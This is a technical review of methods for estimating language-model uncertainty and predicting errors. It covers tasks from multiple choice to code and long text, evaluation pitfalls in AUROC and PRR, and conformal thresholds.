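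Probability vectors suit questions whose correct answer is a distribution, such as the chance of sun, cloud or rain tomorrow. The model states its probabilities in every sample, and the risk measures how much they differ between samples. If every sample gives 50% to each of two outcomes, the risk is zero. If half the samples give 90% and 10% and the other half give the reverse, the risk is 0.37. The same formula was used to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the entropy within each prompt.

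This divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. The formula in the table is correct if the sampled vector comes first and the candidate answer second, as in the paper's proof. The paper's general definition of risk puts them in the opposite order. For samples of 90% and 50%, the best answer would then be 75% instead of the mean, 70%.

### A set worked by hand

Suppose someone asks which oceans border the United States, and three samples give these answers:

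- Atlantic, Pacific
- Atlantic, Arctic
- Pacific, Arctic

Each ocean appears in two of the three samples, so the best answer contains all three oceans. That answer is correct (the Arctic Ocean borders Alaska), although no sample contained the full list. It differs from each sample by one ocean, so its average distance is 1. The formula gives the same value, since each ocean contributes 1/3. Any of the sampled answers would have distances of 0, 2 and 2, for a higher average of 1.33.

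Now suppose the samples are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". No ocean appears in at least half of them, so the best answer is the empty set, which amounts to abstaining. Its risk is also 1, so this case gets the same uncertainty as the previous one, which produced a complete answer. This happens because the distance counts items regardless of list length.

Unlike entropy, the risk depends on how far apart the answers are. If half of the samples list the Atlantic and Pacific and the other half add the Arctic, the entropy is 0.69 and the risk is 0.5. If the other half list only the Indian and Arctic, the entropy is still 0.69 but the risk is 2.

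Tomov and colleagues prove that, if there is one true answer, the risk never exceeds the average distance between the samples and that answer. This is because, by definition, the best answer has the lowest average distance to the samples of all possible answers, including the true one. If the risk is high, the model's answers must therefore be far from the truth on average. They can also be far from the truth when the risk is low, since a model that always answers "Glasgow" has a risk of zero even if the answer is wrong.

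### Does the distance help?

The experiments used four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and 20 samples per prompt. The combined answers were often better than those from beam search. For the largest model on MAQA, a set of questions that each have several right answers, the number of wrong or missing items fell from 0.58 to 0.53 per correct item. F1, which balances wrong items against missing ones, rose only from 0.695 to 0.698. On trivia and translation, quality hardly changed. The gains came mainly from prompts where the samples disagreed.

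For the uncertainty scores, the following figures, which can be read like AUROC, give the chance that the worse of two beam-search outputs has the higher uncertainty. They are new averages of the paper's results for the four models:

| Task and measure of quality | Bayes risk | Semantic entropy | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, correct or not | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Several right answers, wrong or missing items | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
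| Several right answers, F1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Translation, COMET quality score | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Summaries, wrong or missing relations | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Summaries, AlignScore for factual consistency | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Stated probabilities, divergence from the key | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Bayes risk has a clear advantage only on summaries. The 0.71 overstates that advantage, because the same distance between relations defines both the score and the quality of the summary. The 0.62 is better evidence, since AlignScore is a separate measure. On questions with several answers, ordinary entropy over the extracted sets also reached 0.80 for wrong or missing items, so the extraction itself seems to provide much of the benefit there.

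The advantage may not carry over to larger models. Tomov and colleagues evaluated uncertainty measures on Qwen 2.5 72B with a score that is 0 for rejecting outputs at random and 1 for rejecting them in the perfect order. Bayes risk was still the best predictor of F1 for sets, at 0.74. It scored 0.26 on translation, behind kernel language entropy at 0.30, and only 0.05 for predicting the AlignScore of summaries.

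These experiments also roughly test the hard-or-soft rule, because they include both semantic entropy (hard) and kernel language entropy (soft). The soft measure was clearly better on translation (0.60 against 0.53) and about level on trivia (0.75 against 0.74). On summaries, both scored 0.50 for AlignScore, no better than guessing. But Nguyen and colleagues found that their soft measure beat semantic entropy on summaries by Phi-3-mini. The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for graded tasks, though soft clustering doesn't guarantee a useful score. For clear categories, the main advantage of hard clustering is simplicity.

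### Choosing a measure from a profile

Another approach is to find out which kinds of uncertainty a task produces and pick a measure that responds to them. Guo and colleagues do this with their four scores for surface form, ambiguity, missing knowledge and errors during generation:

1. Average each score over a dataset to get the task's profile.
2. For each candidate uncertainty measure, compute its mutual information with each of the four scores. This gives the measure's profile.
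3. Rescale the profiles so that only relative differences count.
4. Choose the measure whose profile has the highest cosine similarity to the task's.

They tested this with eight measures, four datasets (150 questions each) and five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the resulting ranking of measures with the ranking by AUROC, on a scale where 1 means the best measures come first. The rankings based on profiles scored 0.966 on average, compared with 0.931 for random rankings and 0.831 for the worst possible one. Their score is about halfway between that of a random ranking and that of a perfect one.

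The same idea can also be used to choose a model, by picking the one whose profile is least like the task's. The theory is that this model is less prone to the task's main kinds of uncertainty. Choosing this way scored 0.899, compared with 0.844 for choosing at random.

The test does not include the most obvious alternative, using one good measure for every task. The profiles also came from the same four datasets as the test, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a new task. An analyst with a few hundred marked answers could compute each measure's AUROC instead of using profiles. Profiles are most promising where no answer key exists, but there is little evidence for them.

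### Multiple choice and short answers

For multiple-choice questions, the natural way to group answers is by option letter. Entropy over the letters can perform very well or only moderately, depending on what it has to predict. Guo and colleagues' entropy score reached an AUROC of 0.87 on CommonsenseQA and 0.96 on TruthfulQA, while Arana and colleagues' very similar score reached only 0.66 on multiple choice.

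The two studies define errors differently. Guo and colleagues looked for questions that the model got wrong in more than 30% of 32 attempts. A model that is right half the time must give varying answers, so entropy is high on such questions almost by definition. Arana and colleagues predicted whether the majority answer was wrong, which is harder and closer to what a user needs to know.

For short factual answers, few measures do better than likelihood. In Tomov and colleagues' trivia test, the probability of the beam-search output scored 0.78, compared with 0.75 for Bayes risk from 20 samples. The best score, 0.79, came from CoCoA, which combines that probability with the output's similarity to the samples. Aichberger and colleagues also found that greedy likelihood performed well, although Cao and colleagues found semantic entropy slightly better on Natural Questions. When token probabilities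 are unavailable, counting normalised strings is a sensible default, since grouping by entailment gave worse results on short answers in *Anchor and Check*.

### Questions with several right answers

When a question has several right answers, the prompt matters as much as the measure. If the prompt asks for only one answer, the model can alternate between valid ones, which looks like uncertainty. If it asks for the complete list, such as all the oceans that border the United States, the samples can be compared item by item. The set formula then gives a separate estimate for each item, so a system can keep the items that most samples include and flag the rest.

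The items still have to be extracted from each answer. Tomov and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this and instructed it to merge synonyms and add nothing that the answer didn't state. If the samples used "the Pacific" and "Pacific Ocean" equally often, an extractor that treated them as different items would give each half the support that the merged item would have.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, the comparison should usually use only the final answers, with a symbolic equality check so that equivalent forms count as the same answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would need a new similarity function to handle formulas.

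A graded distance suits only some numerical questions. If the answer to an arithmetic problem is 42, 41 is wrong, and the formula for labels applies. If the question is the population of New York in millions, 8.4 is almost as good as 8.5. With absolute error as the distance, the best estimate is the median of the samples, and the risk is their average distance from it.

Spread predicted mathematical errors moderately well in Arana and colleagues' study, but worse than guessing for one model in Taparia and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of answers changed when models checked their own work. That change identified difficult questions with an AUROC of 0.84 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions. Checking probably catches slips in multi-step calculations, which choosing a single option doesn't involve.

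### Code

In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual uncertainty measures work on code, where changing one character can change what a program does. They gave 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL (a language for database queries) to five GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models. For each problem, each model generated one program with greedy decoding and ten by sampling at temperature 1.

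Semantic entropy with an entailment classifier was close to guessing in nearly every setting, because the classifier put almost all the programs in one group. As with function calls, entailment was the wrong test. Bouchard and colleagues instead asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input, and computed entropy over the resulting groups. They call this functional entropy. These are the AUROCs for detecting incorrect programs, averaged over the five models:

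| Score | Programs generated | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 11 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | 11 | 0.78 | 0.67 | not available |
| Asking the model if its program is correct | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Least certain token | 1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

CodeBLEU compares programs by their wording, parse trees and data flow. The least certain token in a program is the one whose leading candidates had the most evenly spread probabilities. Its uncertainty is a better measure than the average across all tokens, because the many predictable tokens in a long program can hide one doubtful choice.

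Functional entropy and two close variants had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The gain was large for Python but negligible for Java, where comparing the form of the programs did as well. Five samples worked nearly as well as ten, and grouping them took at most 15 comparisons.

The judge rarely grouped programs that behave differently. It more often separated equivalent ones, which affected 10% to 18% of the Python programs and perhaps as many as 45% of the SQL queries. No judge can be perfect, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

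Running the programs gives stronger evidence. If good tests exist, a system can check correctness directly. Without them, it can run all the samples on the same inputs and group those with the same outputs. Bouchard and colleagues recommend execution where it is reliable, but they warn that tests written by a model may share the program's mistakes. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups programs by symbolic execution, which follows a program's logic with symbols in place of specific inputs. Its method abstains if the entropy is above a threshold.

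These methods all miss a bug that appears in every sample. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) addresses this by pooling programs from several models, which are less likely to share a mistake, and reports a stronger correlation with correctness. It covers only tasks with one correct behaviour. If a request such as "write a simple game" allows several, correct programs will fall into different groups and the entropy will be high even though the programs are correct.

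### Translation and summaries

Translations of one sentence usually share most of their meaning, so grouping them by meaning loses information about small differences. Graded similarity does better, but even the best scores in Tomov and colleagues' test put two translations in the right order only 60% of the time. The samples may be too similar for their spread to be informative. Word overlap was the best existing measure that doesn't use token probabilities in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, and it takes little compute, so it is a reasonable choice.

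Two good summaries can select different facts, so whole texts are hard to compare. Splitting them into relations helps because two summaries can agree on one relation and differ on another, but the choice of measure still matters. For AlignScore, ordinary entropy over the extracted graphs reached only 0.54, compared with 0.62 for Bayes risk. Entropy treats two graphs that differ in one relation as completely different, so it would count 20 slightly different summaries as 20 separate answers.

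However, a missing relation isn't necessarily an error. If half of the samples mention a company's profits and the other half mention its new director, all of them may be accurate, but the set formula counts both facts as uncertain. The formula therefore measures whether the model would produce the same content again, which is only indirectly related to whether that content is true.

### Long factual text

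A single score for a long answer can't show which statements are doubtful. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most existing methods need to be adapted to score individual claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of scoring claims on 500 biographies and 400 descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models each wrote one original response and ten samples per prompt. A language model then checked the claims against Wikipedia.

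The simplest method splits only the original response into claims. For each claim, a small classifier estimates the probability that each sampled response entails it, and the average is the claim's confidence score. If three of ten samples clearly support a claim and the others don't mention it, the score is about 0.3.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment of each claim by whole responses | 0.77 | 0.69 |
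| Graph linking claims and responses | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Entailment of each sentence by whole responses | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |

These AUROCs are averages over the five models, using the best variant of each method for each model, so they are slightly inflated. The graph method also has to split all ten samples into claims and merge the duplicates, for almost no gain. Scoring sentences is less accurate because one sentence often contains both true and false claims.

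The question-based method is a version of Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies. It did badly because many small claims don't lead to a question with one answer. For example, a model might turn the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the answers vary even if the claim is true. The test doesn't refute Farquhar and colleagues' results, because it used one question per claim, while they used six questions and larger claims.

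*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) also uses questions, but combines consistency between samples with a measure of how faithful the model is to its own text. The paper reports better results than existing methods on two datasets of long answers.

A system can also delete the doubtful claims and rewrite the text from the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this removes 23 of the 28 false ones, but also 27 of the 72 true ones. This may be worthwhile for a medical leaflet but not for a first draft that someone will check.

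The entailment method penalises true claims that the other samples omit. Counting only contradictions against a claim would avoid this, but it did worse for all five models on both datasets. Facts that a model has learned well seem to recur across its responses, so an omission is some evidence against the claim.

With about 25 claims per response and ten samples, the method needs 250 classifier comparisons, but using more than five samples brought almost no improvement. The average over claims worked better as an overall score than the minimum. Its correlation with a biography's accuracy was 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for semantic entropy over whole responses.

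### A table of tasks and measures

The task mostly determines the objective function, and the filter depends on how people will use the system. If users will word their requests differently, the prompt should vary in every row of the table below, and if a model will grade the outputs, the grader should vary too. Cells marked E are based on experiments with that kind of task, and cells marked A are based on argument. "Sampling" means generating repeated outputs from a fixed prompt.

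| Task | What to vary | Objective function | Cheapest adequate measure | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Sampling (E); order of options if it can change in use (A) | Same option (E) | Entropy over five answers (E) | The model repeats a wrong option (E) |
| Short factual answers | Sampling spread over paraphrases (E) | Same normalised string (E) | Likelihood of one greedy output, with nothing varied (E) | Rewordings lower the likelihood (E) |
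| Several right answers | Sampling, with a prompt that asks for all answers (E) | Distance between sets (E) | Bayes risk over extracted sets (E) | Valid alternatives look like doubt if the prompt asks for one (A) |
| Mathematics | Sampling (E) | Symbolic equality of final answers (A) | Entropy over five final answers (E) | Wrong answers can vary less than right ones (E) |
| Code | Sampling (E) | Same behaviour (E) | Least certain token in one program (E) | Entailment puts nearly all programs in one group (E) |
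| Translation | Sampling (E) | Graded similarity (E) | Word overlap between samples (E) | Even the best scores are weak (E) |
| Summaries | Sampling (E) | Distance between sets of relations (E) | Word overlap between samples (E) | Different choices of content look like doubt (A) |
| Long factual text | Sampling whole responses (E) | Entailment of each claim (E) | Average entailment over five samples (E) | Filtering also removes true claims (E) |
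| Essays | Sampling (A) | Graded similarity (A) | None established | Variety in style or argument looks like doubt (A) |

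## Testing whether the score predicts errors

A measure that worked in a published study can still fail on another model or another set of questions. An analyst can test it with a few hundred questions that have known answers:

1. Collect questions like those that users will ask.
2. Generate the answer the system would show, along with any extra samples the score needs.
3. Mark each shown answer as right or wrong.
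4. Compute the uncertainty score without using the marks.
5. Measure how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones, and do the same for a few simple baselines.

Good baselines are the length of the answer, the likelihood of the greedy output and the model's stated confidence. A score that needs ten samples should predict errors better than all three of them.

The number of wrong answers limits the precision of the test. With 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.02 in AUROC between two scores could easily be due to chance. Testing a score on a more accurate model takes more questions because the model makes fewer mistakes.

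### Ranking and calibration

AUROC requires every answer to be either right or wrong. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) also works for graded quality, such as the quality of a translation. The analyst rejects the most uncertain answers first, tracks the average quality of the rest, and computes the area under that curve:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

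Random rejection gives 0 and a perfect order gives 1. A negative value is worse than chance.

In the AUROC example, the two wrong answers scored 0.9 and 0.4 and the two right ones 0.5 and 0.1. Rejecting the highest scores first gives accuracies of 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1 after zero, one, two and three rejections, an average of 0.67. Random rejection averages 0.50 and perfect rejection 0.79, so the PRR is 0.17/0.29, or 0.57. Only a few answers remain near the end of the curve, so a single confident mistake there can change the ratio a lot. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) stops the curve at 75% rejection because a system that rejects everything has no practical use.

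Calibration is separate from how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It requires, for example, that answers with 70% confidence be right 70% of the time. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and a score assigns 0.70 to every answer. The score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its PRR is 0, so it is useless for deciding which answers to reject. If a score instead assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30.

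An analyst can turn a ranking score into a calibrated one by measuring the error rate at each level of the score and reporting that rate instead. Entropy in nats isn't a probability, so it needs a conversion like this before its calibration can be tested. The conversion keeps the order of the answers, so it can't repair a bad ranking. Ou and colleagues therefore evaluated their 21 methods on ranking and calibration separately.

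### How the correctness check changes the winner

The third step of the test is the easiest to get wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 14 earlier studies in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, ten of which tested only question answering. Some studies marked answers by word overlap with the answer key and others by a language model's judgement, and the two methods often disagree.

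Random marking errors do limited harm. If a check flips each mark with probability p, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. The formula is exact when half of the answers are wrong. If only a fifth are wrong, the same noise lowers 0.80 to about 0.70, because a larger share of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

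Systematic errors are worse, because they can favour one score over another. To see how much, Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most flattering check for each score in turn. These are the shares of question-answering tests in which each score ranked among the top three:

| Score | Average over several judges | Most flattering check |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
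| Greedy likelihood | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Average token negative log-likelihood | 13% | 44% |

A researcher could quadruple the apparent success of the least likely token just by changing how a program marks the answers.

Their main remedy is to have several judges mark every answer, using different models and instructions. The analyst computes the AUROC from each judge's marks and averages the results. With one judge, the choice of judge alone can give the AUROC a standard deviation of 0.04. Averaging over four judges roughly halves that, and using more than about ten reduces it little further.

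Tasks with an exact check avoid the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests, and writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. Most model judges did badly on the writing tasks because a valid text can differ completely in meaning from the reference text. An analyst can also test a measure without marking any answers, for example by shuffling more and more of the words in a passage and checking that uncertainty rises on questions about it.

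These results were all combined using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each test counts as a game between two scores, and a score rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of winning their next game. No score was best on every kind of task, and simple scores were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

### Is the score only measuring length?

Answer length ranked in the top three in nearly a third of the tests, even though it doesn't measure what the answer says. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and a check marks 60% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones as wrong. A score based only on length would then have an AUROC of 0.71.

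The check can create this pattern. Suppose the true error rate is 20% at both lengths, but a word-overlap rule also rejects half of the correct long answers because they contain many words that aren't in the answer key. The marked error rate for long answers is then 60%, and length appears to have an AUROC of 0.71 when its true AUROC is 0.5. The likelihood of a whole text falls with length, so the same mistake would inflate the AUROC of a likelihood score.

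Dividing by length does not reliably fix the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that it does harm in nearly all settings, yet in their own question-answering results semantic entropy did much better with it than without. A more direct check is to group answers of similar length and compute the AUROC within each group. If it drops to about 0.5 in every group, the score was measuring length.

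### Three versions of the same question

Most tests use questions with one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* examines what happens with other questions, using 539 matched triplets. The researchers started from questions with several right answers and had GPT-5 write three versions of each:

- **One right answer.** The question contains enough detail to single out one answer.
- **Several right answers.** The question asks for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
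- **Ambiguous.** A key detail is missing, as in a question about the main language of "that region".

People checked every question and rewrote many of them, including more than a third of the ambiguous ones. Answers to the three versions were similar in length, so length can't explain the differences between them.

The experiment covered 16 uncertainty scores and five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 marked the answers and agreed with a person on at least 98% of a sample for each version. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct. These are the average PRRs for some of the scores:

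| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer + ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
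| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Number of groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

Semantic density measures how much of the probability across sampled answers falls on those close in meaning to the greedy answer. It was the best score on questions with one right answer, but its performance dropped more than that of most other scores when the questions changed. All 16 averages were lower in all the other settings.

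Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several right answers. If a model splits its probability evenly among N valid answers, the likelihood score of each is −ln(1/N) = ln N. With three valid answers, the score is 1.10, although the model is never wrong. A model that splits its probability evenly between one right and one wrong answer scores only 0.69.

On ambiguous questions, by contrast, the models usually answered one reading consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Moving a single threshold can't fix both problems, because making it strict enough to reject more answers to ambiguous questions also rejects more valid answers.

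The averages hide large differences between models. These are the PRRs of semantic entropy:

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer + ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |

Llama 3.3 70B accounts for nearly two thirds of the average fall on questions with several right answers, while two of the models hardly changed. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that small models may know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it. If so, the problem will get worse as models learn more. The GPT-4.1 figures are also less certain than they look, because the model got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong.

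The harm from ambiguous questions is more consistent across models, but the prompt contributed to it by telling models to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer. Models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. A system that invites questions might behave quite differently.

### Why spread works when one answer is right

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why entropy predicts errors on ordinary trivia but not on questions with several valid answers. Let p*(y) be the true distribution of answers and p(y) the model's. The model's expected surprise at the true answers splits into two parts:

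−Σ p* ln p = −Σ p* ln p* + Σ p* ln (p*/p)

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution over answers. The second is the model's error, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. If only one answer is right, the entropy is zero and the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

If error is measured as the negative log of the probability given to the right answer, high entropy guarantees some error. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.50, neither answer can have a probability above 0.8, so the error is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

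Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is overall. If entropy is below 0.2, some answer has a probability of at least about 0.95, but it may be the wrong one. Let L be the model's average error over all questions and s the share of questions with entropy this low. The share of these low-entropy questions on which the favoured answer is right is at least

1 − L / (−ln 0.05 × s)

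With L = 0.5 and s = 0.6, that is 72%. With L = 2, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem shows that confident mistakes must be rare if the model is good on average, but it doesn't help to find them.

Both guarantees no longer hold when several answers are valid. A model that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each has an error of zero if the true distribution is also an even split, but an error of 0.69 if only A is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any predicted distribution p over K possible answers, one true distribution makes the error zero and another makes it at least ln K, so no formula that uses only p can distinguish the two cases.

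They tested this on questions with several valid answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each one occurs with the question's subject in a body of text. For the parts of the "fire triangle", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. Existing scores performed close to chance.

That is a harsher result than in *Why Don't You Know?*, partly because the two studies define error differently. If a model always answers "heat", *Why Don't You Know?* would mark it correct every time. *The Illusion of Certainty* would give it infinite error, because the model assigns no probability to fuel and oxygen. The definition in *Why Don't You Know?* is more relevant for someone who wants only one correct answer.

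### Wrong answers that repeat in every sample

If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, every measure of spread is at its minimum. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that most current methods measure the consistency of a model's answers rather than their correctness, and so give a false sense of safety. Measures of spread do measure only consistency, but consistency is still evidence of correctness. In Arana and colleagues' experiment, errors were far rarer when all five samples agreed.

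The share of unanimous answers that are wrong depends heavily on the questions. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose a score meant to separate correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. It uses logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion discards the logits' overall level. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10. Ma and colleagues expect that level to be higher where the model has had more relevant training.

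They group the sampled answers by meaning and compute, for a group C,

U = −(1/n) Σ_{i in C} (average logit of the tokens in answer i)

where n is the number of samples. If all five samples agree and their average logit is 20, U is −20. If all five agree on another question with an average logit of 15, U is −15, which counts as more uncertain. Semantic entropy is zero for both.

| Model and questions | Wrong when all samples agree | AUROC when all agree, Semantic Energy | AUROC on all questions, semantic entropy | AUROC on all questions, Semantic Energy |
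|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 44% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese questions | 23% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The error rates in the table are derived from the precision that Ma and colleagues report for a constant score. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 when all the samples agree, so AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 are a modest improvement.

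It is less clear that the level of the logits is responsible. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training loss, so training doesn't force the level to mean anything. Ma and colleagues also compare Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy, although ordinary likelihood can vary too among questions whose sampled answers all agree. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compare it with both. With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, Semantic Energy had a PRR of 0.754, semantic entropy 0.641 and the highest probability of any sampled answer 0.738, so token probabilities gave most of the improvement over semantic entropy. On AmbigQA, a set of often ambiguous questions, Semantic Energy scored 0.392, below both semantic entropy (0.421) and the highest probability (0.483).

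A stronger remedy is to use information from outside the samples, such as a web search, a unit test or a model from another company. These sources can also be wrong, but they are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

### Does it help to detect ambiguity separately?

The impossibility result in *The Illusion of Certainty* covers formulas that use only the distribution of answers. A system can also use the question itself or the model's internal state. Staliūnaitė and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and then combine two error predictors:

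predicted error = (1 − a) × predictor for clear questions + a × predictor for ambiguous questions

The same entropy can then count as a strong warning on a clear question and a weak one on an ambiguous question. These are the PRRs for Qwen3-14B:

| Score | Questions | Alone | With predicted ambiguity | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
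| | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| CoCoA | AmbigQA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| Six scores combined | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large for semantic entropy but small for better scores, and they may not come from detecting ambiguity. The classifier detects it only weakly (AUROC 0.61 to 0.73), yet its predictions often helped more than the true labels did. For a score based on repeated prompting, the predictions raised the PRR on TriviaQA from 0.204 to 0.568, whereas the PRR with the true labels was 0.196. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the classifier partly detects difficult questions.

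The method needs training questions with ambiguity labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they report results, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Setting a threshold

Once a score ranks answers well, someone has to decide when the system should abstain. If the score has been converted to a calibrated probability of error, the threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is relative to abstaining. For example, if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as passing the question to a person, the system should abstain whenever the probability of error is above 10%.

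If there is no agreement on how to weigh wrong answers against rejected ones, an analyst can set a target error rate and pick the threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting it, much as Badshah and colleagues did for judges. The analyst should then check the error rate on a separate set of marked answers.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any model and any score. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, use this procedure:

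1. Compute the uncertainty score for a set of marked calibration questions.
2. Keep only the scores of questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Choose a rate α, such as 0.1, and set the threshold so that a share 1 − α of those scores are at or below it.
4. Answer a new question only if its score is at or below the threshold.

The standard version includes a small correction for sample size. With n correct answers, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), with the rank rounded up. For 99 correct answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score.

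The system is guaranteed to accept at least 90% of its correct answers if the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that they could all have come from one shuffled pile.

This guarantee doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its score is a random number. The threshold accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so the guarantee holds, but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. Reducing that to 10% would require rejecting 85% of the wrong answers while still accepting 90% of the right ones, which no conformal step can achieve with a bad score. The paper's abstract promises a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but its theorem doesn't provide one.

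The experiments don't settle the matter:

| α | Correct answers accepted | All answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.1% | 55.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 75.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.20 | 83.5% | 89.4% | 17.8% |

The error rates are below α each time, but the table doesn't match the printed procedure. A higher α lowers the threshold, which should make the system accept fewer answers, but the table shows it accepting more. The experiments may have used a different rule. Badshah and colleagues' method for judges limits errors among the verdicts given, so it is a better model for anyone who needs that kind of guarantee.

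Repeated errors also get past a conformal threshold. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine of ten samples. The base uncertainty score is 0.55, just under the abstention threshold of 0.58. They multiply the odds of uncertainty by a factor between 1 and 2 that reflects how fragile the groups of answers look. This raises the score to 0.62, and the system abstains. If the model had named Sydney in all ten samples, the base score would have been zero, and the multiplication would have left it there.

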